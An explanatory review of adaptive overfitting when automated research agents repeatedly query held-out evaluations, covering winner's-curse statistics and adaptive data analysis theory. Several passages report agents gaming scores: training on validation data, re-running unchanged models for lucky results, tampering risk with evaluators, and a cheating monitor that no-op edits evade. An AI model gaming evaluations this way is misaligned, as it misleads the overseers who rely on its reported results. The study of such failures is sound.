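# Adaptive overfitting of held-out evaluations by automated research agents

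## Held-out tests and the argument that agents wear them out

Machine learning researchers usually judge a model by its score on a holdout, a finite set of labelled examples kept out of training. Adaptive overfitting is the part of a holdout score that exceeds the model's performance on new examples because someone chose or shaped the model using feedback from that holdout. The problem is old, but until recently only humans made these choices. AI research agents now make them too. They propose a change to a model, run it, read the score and decide what to try next, sometimes hundreds of times against one set of examples.

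Some builders of automated research agents warn about adaptive overfitting. *MAGNET* (2026), which describes an automated system for producing specialised models, says that using one evaluation set across many versions risks this overfitting, and advises developers to reserve a separate test set for the final report. *AutoLR* (2026), on automated experiments with industrial recommender systems, lists the same risk first among its reliability problems. Both warnings rest on an argument that agents will use up held-out tests sooner than human research communities have.

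### Training, validation and test sets

*Methodology* (Sheldon, 2014), a set of lecture slides, introduces the subject with an example in which the US Postal Service pays a dollar for every mistake made by a classifier that tells handwritten 4s from 9s. The service needs to know how often the classifier will err on new mail so that it can set next year's budget, and which of several versions will err least so that it can choose between them. It can't determine either from the training data, because a model may do well on those examples simply by having memorised them.

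When data is plentiful, the textbook approach is to divide the examples at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set, for instance half for training and a quarter for each of the others. Developers fit models on the training set, compare them on the validation set to pick one, and then score that one on the test set. In the textbook page that Sheldon reproduces, the statisticians Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman recommend keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

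A validation set differs from a test set in how people use it. If a team looks at its test scores, changes the model and tests again, its test set has become a validation set. This happens all the time. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts how practitioners put their test sets on the internet for everyone to use, although the statistical rule was to keep test data locked away.

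### Why a fresh holdout is unbiased, and how large its error is

The quantity that developers want is population performance: the score a model would get on unlimited fresh examples from the same source as the holdout. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, write it as

V(A) = E[s(A, W)],

where A is the system, W is an example drawn at random from the source, and s is the score on that example, between 0 and 1. A holdout supplies n such examples, and the holdout score is the average of s over them. Suppose the developers settled on A without any knowledge of which examples landed in the holdout. Then the expected score on each example is V(A), and so is the expected average. One holdout may happen to be easy and another hard, but neither error is more likely to favour the model. That is the sense in which a fresh holdout is unbiased.

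The reasoning assumes that A is independent of the holdout. Once a developer keeps A because it did well on these n examples, A depends on them, and the equality no longer follows.

An unbiased score can still differ noticeably from the model's true accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. Under that assumption, an accuracy p on n independent right-or-wrong questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets 80% on 2,000 examples, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 78.2% to 81.8%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many examples.

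The formula understates the error when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, because grouped questions carry less information than their number suggests. On a reading-comprehension test, Miller found a true standard error three times the naive one. The formula is also unreliable for small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions of a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is plainly wrong. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against confidence intervals based on the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

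Research decisions usually depend on the difference between two models' scores, and the noise in that difference depends on how similar the models are. If both score about 80% on separate sets of 2,000 examples, the difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If they are tested on the same 2,000 examples, some of the noise cancels. Miller's formula for paired scores gives a standard error of about 0.9 points when the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, and about 0.4 when it is 0.9, as it might be after a small edit. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, notes that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is frequently within the noise. Its re-analysis of one public comparison found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. An agent that accepts every change that raises the score will therefore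 accept some that had no effect.

### What a research agent does

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes the cycle. The agent receives a task and a grader, then proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. AutoResearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a small and much-copied example. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the agent edits a training script, trains a language model for about five minutes and reads a validation metric. It commits the change if the metric improved and rolls it back otherwise. The metric is bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text outside its training data, and lower is better. A blog post by techntrek (2026) puts the pace at roughly 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

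A query is one submission of a model to the holdout, together with the feedback it returns. A query is adaptive if the agent chose the model based on feedback from earlier queries to the same holdout. An agent that tests 100 settings from a list written beforehand makes 100 non-adaptive queries. If an agent instead uses the result of run 12 to design run 13, run 13 is an adaptive query.

In a keep-or-revert loop, earlier test results influence later candidates through both the code and the agent's memory. In the system that *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) examines, the agent compares each result with the current best version, and a version that improves on it becomes the new baseline. The agent also logs each hypothesis, the exact change and the result, and reads the log in later sessions, so even a reverted change can influence the next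 proposal.

The first route makes mistakes persist because the loop uses a result that scored well by luck as the starting point for later work. *AutoLR* calls this mechanism the "KEEP ratchet". In an ordinary comparison, the lucky score would be just one wrong number in a table.

A developer can still keep a final holdout out of the agent's reach. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), an agent searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts. The final holdout, covering 2017 to 2025, was not in the agent's working directory during the search, and the researchers constructed it afterwards. A score from such a holdout is unbiased in the sense above, however many queries the agent made on other data, as long as nobody returns to the search after seeing the score and the agent has not found the same data elsewhere.

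### The argument in four premises

The case that agents wear out held-out tests sooner than people did rests on four premises:

1. A finite holdout that guides choices can overstate the performance of the model it helped to choose.
2. The overstatement can grow with the number of queries, and with how strongly later candidates depend on earlier answers.
3. Research agents make more such queries per unit of time than human research communities do.
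4. Whatever kept human reuse of holdouts mostly harmless does not protect agents.

The later sections test these premises against theory and experiment. They are not equally secure.

Few people dispute that a reused holdout can mislead. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, uses an example from a cartoon. If you test enough colours of jelly bean for a link with acne, one will eventually pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. Model selection works the same way. In a simulation in the blog post *train test split* (2025), the setting that scored best out of 24 on a 100-example test scored, on average, 1.5 points above its true performance.

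The claim that the overstatement can grow also has good support. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured a selection bias that rose slowly, from 0.11 accuracy points with 2 candidates to 0.27 with 80. In theory, adaptive queries are the greater concern. According to *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), error bounds for queries fixed in advance worsen only with the logarithm of the number of queries, but no such rule holds for adaptive queries in general. Sun and colleagues note that picking the best of several candidates and testing over many rounds would both produce false improvements even if every round had fresh data, while letting earlier answers shape later candidates does harm only when the data are reused. Still, both statistical premises concern what can happen, and a worst-case bound does not measure what usually happens.

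The premise about speed compares agents with whole communities, so it is less obvious than it would be for a single agent and a single researcher. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, appears in the evaluations of more than 15,000 papers, according to a count cited in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay. At 12 runs an hour, one agent would need about 52 days to make 15,000 queries, far less than the years the papers took. However, the count leaves out the many evaluations behind each paper, so it does not show how long an agent would need to match the community's real total.

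The argument depends mostly on its last premise. Human researchers also queried finite holdouts adaptively for years, yet *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. If the statistical premises and a large number of queries were enough to ruin a test, many of those competitions should show more overfitting than they do. The argument therefore needs a reason why agents would differ from human researchers.

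Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, collect several explanations for how little human researchers have overfit held-out tests. Competing models tend to make the same predictions, so there are fewer truly different candidates to choose among. Tasks with many classes are harder to overfit. They themselves propose that successful strategies amount to short lists of familiar choices, too short to encode much about the quirks of one holdout. Any of these explanations might also hold for agents. In their experiments, agents ran for up to several hundred iterations on each of eight datasets, seeing only scores, and validation results stayed close to results on examples the agents never queried.

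Sun and colleagues did find a gap between measured and true improvement. In one version of their loop, the best-scoring candidate of a round replaced the current system only if it scored higher on a reused set of 2,000 examples. A run of 200 rounds had about 13 replacements. On average, the reused set overstated the final improvement by 0.43 points, but the true improvement was about 7 points, so most of the measured gain was real. The two results conflict less than they seem to, and neither shows that a holdout has stopped being useful.

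### Four problems that resemble adaptive overfitting

A benchmark score can be too optimistic even when the developer has received no feedback from the holdout. People often confuse the different causes of optimistic scores, which call for different remedies.

Leakage occurs when test examples get into the training data. For example, a company might train a language model on a web crawl that includes benchmark questions with their answers. The model's score is then inflated from the first query, so limiting queries would not help. To prevent this, Bertran and colleagues barred their agents from using pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark. Agents can also cause leakage themselves, as they did in the same study when they were given direct access to the validation examples and told to maximise the score at all costs. They trained on those examples.

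When the data in real use differ from the benchmark, the holdout score may be accurate for the benchmark's population but not for the one the model will serve. A postal classifier that developers trained and tested on clean scans will do worse on envelopes that got wet in the rain. *train test split* reports that the machine learning researcher Ben Recht calls this "contextual" overfitting and distinguishes it from adaptive overfitting, in which performance falls on a new sample from the same source. The remedy for contextual overfitting is to test on data from the setting where the model will be used.

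An agent with access to the evaluation script might tamper with it, for example by making it skip the examples that the model gets wrong. The resulting score would no longer measure performance on the holdout. Karpathy's rules forbid the agent to change the evaluation code, and *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a loop in which the evaluator, not the agent, controls the measurements. These precautions do not prevent adaptive overfitting, because it works through correctly computed scores.

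Of the four, benchmark-specific gains are the hardest to tell apart from adaptive overfitting. For example, an agent might discover that every answer in one mathematics benchmark is a whole number and instruct the model to round. The gain will hold on new questions from that benchmark, so by the definition above it is not adaptive overfitting. On another mathematics test, where some answers are fractions, the gain disappears or turns into a loss. Detecting a benchmark-specific gain therefore requires a different test of the same ability, not just the fresh examples from the original source that would expose adaptive overfitting.

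## Picking the best of many noisy runs

Suppose an agent writes down 1,000 training settings in advance, trains a model with each, scores every model on the same holdout and keeps the one with the highest score. None of its queries is adaptive, but the winning score is still likely to be too high, because the top-scoring model tends to be one whose score was inflated by the holdout's sampling error. This upward bias is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates the value of an oil field tends to win it.

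The excess counts as adaptive overfitting because the choice of model depended on feedback from the holdout. But a person who picked the best of the same 1,000 scores from a spreadsheet would get the same bias, without a feedback loop or an agent.

### The expected best of k equal candidates

The bias is easiest to calculate when all k candidates are equally good and their errors are independent. Write V for their common population performance, s for the standard error of a score, and Z₁, …, Zₖ for independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Candidate i scores V + sZᵢ, and the winner's expected score is

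V + s·mₖ, where mₖ = E[max(Z₁, …, Zₖ)].

The whole of s·mₖ is luck. For models that get 80% of examples right, s is about 0.9 points on 2,000 examples and half that on 8,000, which gives these values:

| Equal candidates (k) | mₖ, in standard errors | Bias with 2,000 examples | Bias with 8,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
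| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |

So with 2,000 examples, the best of 1,000 equal models looks about 2.9 points better than it is.

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. For any positive t, exp(t·mₖ) is at most the expected value of exp(t·max Zᵢ), which is at most the sum of the k expected values of exp(tZᵢ). That sum equals k·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives mₖ ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The bound is tightest at t = √(2 ln k), where it becomes mₖ ≤ √(2 ln k).

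In the example, going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds only about half a point to the bias, and a bias of 5 points would take tens of millions of equally good candidates. An agent that only works through a longer list won't quickly overfit a holdout of this size. The bias matters most late in a search, when the remaining improvements are a few tenths of a point and luck may inflate the best score from several hundred runs by ten times that much.

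Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the bias. Suppose true performance varies across the 1,000 candidates with a standard deviation of 2 points, while s stays at 0.9. A high score then more often reflects a good model. On average, the winner would score 7.1 points above the typical candidate, with 5.9 points coming from better true performance and 1.2 from luck. The bias also shrinks when the candidates tend to make the same mistakes.

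### Random seeds, and why more test examples don't remove their effect

A score depends on luck in training as well as in the choice of test examples. Training starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. If a developer trains twice with the same recipe but different seeds, the two models will usually differ a little in population performance. A score is therefore the sum of the recipe's average performance, the effect of the seed, and the sampling error of the holdout, and a larger holdout shrinks only the sampling error.

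Suppose that true accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that an agent tries 100 equally good recipes once each. On 2,000 test examples, the top score will exceed its recipe's average performance by about 2.6 points. On 200,000 examples, the excess is still about 1.3 points. To reduce it further, the agent would have to train each recipe several times and average the scores. Using four seeds per recipe would halve the contribution from seed variation but take four times as much training compute.

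Whether it is an error to rely on a lucky seed's score depends on what the developer claims. The gain is real for that particular trained model and will show up on new examples if a company deploys it, but it doesn't show that the training method is better, because it will disappear when someone else retrains with that method. Research agents mostly propose methods, so for them, relying on a lucky seed is usually a mistake.

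### Evidence from model selection

Cawley and Talbot (2010) gave an early account of this problem in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They argued that when a validation method is used to choose between models, low variance matters at least as much as the lack of bias that researchers often praised. In one experiment, they kept the training set fixed and varied two hyperparameters (settings that a developer fixes before training) over a grid, then picked the best setting on each of 100 random validation sets. With 64 validation examples, the resulting models ranged from badly underfitted to badly overfitted, while with 256 the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the true optimum. Noise in the small validation sets had inflated the winner's score and had also often led to the choice of a worse model.

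They found the same thing on 13 standard datasets. One version of their classifier had two hyperparameters, while a more flexible version had a separate one for every input feature. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. In practice it was significantly better on just one dataset. On the heart disease data, the flexible version had the better selection score but misclassified 22.8% of test cases, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

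Cawley and Talbot also examined the common shortcut of tuning once on all the data, then repeatedly splitting the same data into training and test parts to measure performance. Compared with retuning inside each split, the shortcut made the classifier look better on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.2 points. The bias was largest on breast cancer data, where three competing algorithms tested without the shortcut were within about 0.2 points of one another, so it could easily have determined which one looked best.

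An inflated score does not harm the choice if the candidates are equally good. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) therefore measured how often a search replaces a better model with a worse one. At any point in a search, the incumbent is the setting with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the current incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent up to that point. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest true improvement of any incumbent over the first setting. If the error starts at 20%, falls to 15% under one incumbent and ends at 16% under a later one, overtuning is 1 point and relative overtuning is 0.2. A relative overtuning above 1 means the search ended with a worse model than it began with.

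These figures come from the records of seven large tuning studies. All the searches included were random or followed a fixed grid, so no setting depended on an earlier score. Excluding the nearly 40% of runs in which tuning hardly improved anything, about 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. The studies differed widely. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some.

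A closer analysis of 14,400 random searches, each of 500 settings, suggests that longer searches make overtuning more likely, though the effect levels off. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Schneider and colleagues also describe an experiment by Schröder and colleagues, on 64 datasets, that separated the bias due to picking a winner from the bias due to an optimiser adapting to validation scores. Larger validation sets reduced the first bias, but the second could persist.

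### Leaderboards and research agents

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that rates language models by visitors' votes. Visitors type their own prompts, compare two anonymous answers and vote for one, so there is no fixed holdout. Picking the best of several noisy scores still leads to the winner's curse, even when the prompts are fresh. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let a few providers test many variants in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4.

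If those 27 variants had been equally good, the best would have scored about 2 standard errors too high. They presumably were not, so some of the winner's lead would have been real. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and limit private variants, for instance to three at a time, which would lower the bias to about 0.85 standard errors for equally good variants. Some of these researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

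Some AI systems that carry out whole research projects have this kind of selection built in. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, audited two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both run several experiments and use an internal scoring step to pick one to develop or report. For each system, the auditors took 20 projects and chose five experiments from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They recorded which experiment the system picked, then reversed the order of the test scores and let it pick again with everything else unchanged.

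The share of trials in which Agent Laboratory picked the experiment with the best validation results fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. For The AI Scientist v2 it fell from 82% to 31.5%, and in almost half the trials that system now picked the experiment with the worst validation results. A system that ignored test results would have made the same choices as before, so test scores influenced the choice, which turns the test set into a validation set. The audit didn't measure how many points this adds to a published result. Readers can't easily detect this kind of selection. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for it, the model was right 53.5% of the time from the finished papers alone, barely better than chance, and 70% of the time with the logs and code.

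Two Anthropic studies from 2026 found that agents can also exploit noise on purpose. In one of them, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, picked the one that scored best, used it to train the next generation of models and repeated the process.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner looked for cheating in 1,601 methods that agents proposed. Their monitor flagged 39, of which 26 were re-runs of an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". It was the only kind of cheating that succeeded. One lucky re-run reached the top three of its leaderboard, but none of the re-runs became a method that the study reported.

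These re-runs made up less than 2% of all the methods, so they alone are a minor problem. But an agent can also get another chance at a lucky score by making a small edit that has no effect and testing the result. This breaks no rule, so a monitor for cheating has no reason to flag it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' best score is biased upwards even without cheating, because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy evaluations. Their benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average. On a single test of that size, the best of 150 models with the same true accuracy of 80% would score about 7 percentage points above that accuracy. The size of the bias in the study is unknown, because its score combined several benchmarks and the methods were not equally good.

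### Correcting the winner's score

The most direct remedy is to score the winner again on a final holdout that played no part in the search. This works only if the developer re-scores the winner alone. Re-scoring the top ten and reporting the best new result is a second, smaller round of selection with its own winner's curse. A claim about a method also needs new training runs, because new test examples don't remove the effect of a lucky random seed.

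Reserving a separate set of examples for the final selection also leaves less data for the search. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque, on 118 datasets, in which this reduction led to worse models.

If there are no fresh examples, the developer can shrink the winning score towards the average of all the candidates. In the earlier example, the variance was τ² = 4 for true performance and s² = 0.8 for sampling error. The corrected estimate keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) = 0.83 of the winner's lead over that average, which reduces a lead of 7.1 points to 5.9. If all the candidates are equally good, τ² is zero and so is the corrected lead.

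*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), an Amazon paper on product experiments, shows that Bayesian estimates, of which this is a simple case, avoid the problem when the assumed distribution of true effects is correct. This condition is hard to meet in an agent's search. If 999 edits do nothing and one is a breakthrough, a bell curve fitted to all 1,000 will shrink the breakthrough's estimated effect far too much.

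Economists have worked on corrections that account for the selection directly. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates and confidence intervals for options chosen because they looked best, such as job-training programmes. One version of the estimate is based on the distribution of the winner's score given that it came first. This condition changes little if the runner-up is far behind, but if the two are close, the winner may well have needed luck to come first, so the estimate falls and the interval widens.

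*Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) points out that scores at the bottom of a ranking have the opposite bias and are too low on average. Some of the ideas a research agent discards are therefore better than they looked.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, think that developers who tune prompts for a language model should estimate how well the whole procedure works, rather than the score of one lucky winner. They want to know how well the prompt returned by a search of a given size will do, on average, on new questions. Their method, SIREN, starts after the search is over, with a frozen shortlist of candidates and a separate pool of test questions. It repeatedly splits the pool in two, using scores on one part to weight the candidates and scores on the other to calculate the reported average. A candidate that was lucky on the first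 part gains weight, but its lucky score isn't included in that average.

SIREN's guarantees apply only to the given shortlist and don't cover how differently another search might have turned out. SIREN also gives higher-scoring candidates only slightly more weight. In the main experiments, a candidate that scored 10 percentage points above another got about 11% more weight. The reported figure is therefore closer to the shortlist's average performance than to that of its best member, which most developers would deploy.

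In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) use resampling to estimate the bias in the top model's score on public leaderboards. They draw a smaller random set of tasks from the benchmark, rank the models again and record how far the new winner's score on those tasks exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They repeat this thousands of times, average the results and rescale the average to the full number of tasks. To check the method, they ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored the winner on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

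On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The correction lowers both to 78.3%. The simple formula, which assumes that all entries are equal and independent, gives an expected bias of about 4.9 points. It can greatly overestimate the bias on a real leaderboard, where most entries are well behind the leaders. The 0.9-point correction is still larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025.

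The corrected scores still don't show which entry is best, because the correction removes only the average effect of luck at each rank and can't identify which of the leaders was lucky. The third entry drops from 78.8% to 78.2%, 0.1 points behind the leaders, while a score on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resampled rankings, and the third entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues therefore place 13 entries in an unresolved top group.

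A larger benchmark would reduce the bias, but slowly, at the same rate as the standard error. The method leaves out variation between repeated runs of the same model, and it may overcorrect when the true differences are about as large as the noise. It also does not correct for developers using earlier scores to design later entries.

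## How feedback makes overfitting worse: the theory of adaptive queries

If an agent fixes its list of candidates in advance, the winner's curse grows only slowly with the length of the list. The best score can become inflated much faster if the agent uses earlier scores to build new candidates. Theorists call this problem adaptive data analysis, and since about 2014 they have worked out how large the inflation can be. Their results mostly concern the worst case, so estimating how close a research agent might come to it requires a separate argument.

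### Why the usual guarantee fails

For a model chosen independently of the holdout, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the score is far from the truth. With n examples, the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k such models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times that. Setting 2k·exp(−2ε²n) to 5% and solving for ε gives

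ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)).

On 10,000 examples, the error is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. For k models and n examples, it is of order √(log k / n).

An analyst here is any person or program that chooses queries. Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder* that when an analyst picks each model after seeing earlier scores, the model is no longer independent of the holdout, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies.

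One can repair the argument, but the guarantee is much weaker. An analyst with a fixed strategy submits different models only after receiving different answers, so it is enough to apply the inequality to every model that some sequence of answers could lead to. A score on n right-or-wrong examples has n + 1 possible values, so there are (n + 1)ᵏ possible sequences of k scores. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to k, which makes the bound on the error of order √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 queries to 10,000 examples, the bound is about 68 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

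Zrnic and Hardt (2019) note in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* that a developer could get the same order of error by splitting the holdout into k pieces and using a new piece for each query. In this case, each query would get 10 examples.

### The boosting attack

A weak guarantee doesn't show that overfitting will happen, but Blum and Hardt also described a simple procedure that produces overfitting on the √(k/n) scale. Suppose a holdout consists of 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so that no model can be expected to get more than 50% of new questions right. An analyst fills in 1,000 answer sheets at random, gets a score for each, and reverses all the answers on every sheet that scored below 50%. For each question, the analyst then submits the answer that most of the sheets now give.

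The expected score of this combined sheet follows in three steps:

1. A random sheet's score has a standard deviation of √(0.25/10,000), or 0.5 points. On average, it lies √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations from 50%, which is 0.4 points. After the reversals, the average sheet is therefore right on 50.4% of the questions.
2. On any one question, about 504 of the 1,000 sheets are expected to be right. The standard deviation of that number is √(1,000 × 0.25) = 15.8.
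3. The majority is wrong if fewer than 500 sheets are right, which is 4/15.8 ≈ 0.25 standard deviations below the expected number. A normal variable stays above that point 60% of the time.

So the combined sheet scores about 60% on the holdout and 50% on new questions. If the analyst had just picked the best of the 1,000 sheets, it would have scored about 50 + 3.24 × 0.5 = 51.6% on the holdout. In general, the combined sheet's expected holdout score is Φ(0.8·√(k/n)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

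| Random sheets (k) | Score of the best sheet | Score of the combined sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

Using ten times as many sheets raises the best single score by less than half a point but roughly triples the combined sheet's lead over 50%.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the sheets that scored below half instead of reversing them. That leaves about 500 sheets, and the combined score drops to about 57%. Weighting each sheet's vote by how far its score is from 50% would raise the combined score to about 62%. The attack still works if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1 point here, so Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places did not prevent it. Blum and Hardt tested the attack in a simulated competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score.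 The public score became strongly biased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

The analyst could have written all 1,000 random sheets in advance. Only the combined sheet depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive query is enough to break the guarantee for fixed candidates.

*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) stresses that the best protection depends largely on the number of rounds of adaptivity, meaning the length of the chain in which each query depends on the one before. The boosting attack has only two rounds, so a developer could defeat it by scoring the random sheets on one half of the holdout and the combined sheet on the other half, where it would get about 50%. In a keep-or-revert loop, every run can depend on the previous one, so 1,000 runs may form a chain of 1,000 rounds, and splitting the holdout that many ways would leave too little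 data for each round.

### Limits on any way of answering

Instead of reporting exact scores, a leaderboard could add random noise to them, as Thresholdout does, or round them heavily. Theorists therefore ask how many adaptive queries any mechanism could answer accurately, where a mechanism is a procedure that estimates population averages from n examples. With exact scores, the worst-case error after k queries grows as √(k/n), so it doubles when the number of queries quadruples. With well-chosen noise, it grows as k^(1/4)/√n, so doubling it takes 16 times as many queries. A noisy mechanism can therefore answer about n² adaptive queries before its error becomes large.

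Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no mechanism with realistic computing time can guarantee accurate answers to more than about n³ adaptive queries on a holdout of n examples. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n², which matches what adding noise can achieve. The holdout must therefore grow at least as fast as √k, where k is the number of adaptive queries. Going from 10,000 queries to a million multiplies the necessary size by 10, compared with 1.5 for queries fixed in advance, where the size only has to grow with log k.

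Both proofs construct an analyst who works out which examples the mechanism holds. The analyst uses a fingerprinting code, a technique invented to trace pirated films. The distributor puts a different pattern of watermarks in each customer's copy, so that an illegal copy can be traced to at least one of the customers behind it. In the proofs, the holdout examples correspond to the customers, and accurate answers correspond to the illegal copy. Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about n² queries to identify one example, then starts again to find the next. Steinke and Ullman's code identifies essentially all of them in about n² queries. The analyst can then ask a question on which those examples are unrepresentative, and the mechanism answers it inaccurately.

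A mechanism might avoid this by analyzing the question itself rather than only evaluating it on its own examples. The analyst therefore encrypts each question so that the mechanism can read only the parts that concern examples it holds. A mechanism with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, so the proofs cover only mechanisms with limited computing power. They also assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and on which much of cryptography depends. Steinke and Ullman also prove a version without these assumptions, but it applies only when each example has very many attributes, on the order of n². Hardt and Ullman point out that genetic studies can have data of roughly this shape, with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome.

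These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every analyst and every population, but they don't imply that a particular agent will overfit after n² queries. Critics have also objected that the analyst in the proofs already knows the population and so, as *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* (2016) argues, has nothing to learn from the data. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, removed this advantage by using one algorithm to choose the population and another, with no inside information, to ask the questions. The n² limit still held, under the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible. But their population still has encryption keys built into its examples, which makes it very different from a collection of photographs or exam questions.

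In *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) showed that the noise is essential if the analyst has unlimited computing power. Such an analyst can defeat a mechanism that uses no randomness after on the order of n·log n queries, by choosing each query so that any accurate answer rules out a constant fraction of the remaining possible holdouts. They obtained the latest version of the proof using ChatGPT. Against analysts with realistic computing power, pseudorandom noise is enough. A leaderboard that publishes exact scores adds neither kind of noise, and the table above shows that the much simpler boosting attack defeats it after about n queries.

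### Why more answer classes help

The coin-flip example has only two possible answers, so learning that one is wrong reveals the right one. With 1,000 classes, ruling out one answer leaves 999 possibilities. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that with m equally likely classes and not too many queries, the worst-case bias is at most of order √(k/(mn)), apart from logarithmic factors. Reaching a given bias therefore takes at least about m times as many queries as it does with two classes. The best practical attack they found, a weighted vote, produces a smaller bias, of order √(k/(m²n)).

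The researchers also tried the attack on ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes. Real analysts don't start from random guesses, so the attacker started with the predictions of a standard model that was right about 75% of the time. The most effective strategy chose only between the model's top two guesses for each image, which turned the task into a two-class problem. With 5,000 queries, the best attack gained about 3 points, compared with 10 points in the coin-flip example at the same ratio of queries to examples.

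The protection from having many classes has limits. Feldman and colleagues suggest taking n as the number of examples that are hard to classify and m as the number of plausible labels for each. If good models usually narrow the answer to two labels, having 1,000 classes will help less than the formula implies with m = 1,000. They also describe an attack that reconstructs some of the labels exactly, as a player does in the board game Mastermind. Its bias is of order k/n, largely regardless of the number of classes. However, the attack requires access to the test inputs, and they knew of no fast way to run it with more than two classes.

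### Natural analysts

Zrnic and Hardt write that the usual reply to all these results is that real analysts aren't adversaries. They tried to define precisely what makes an ordinary analyst safer. In their model, an analyst has an internal state, updates it after each answer and uses it to choose the next query. They restrict how earlier answers can affect that state.

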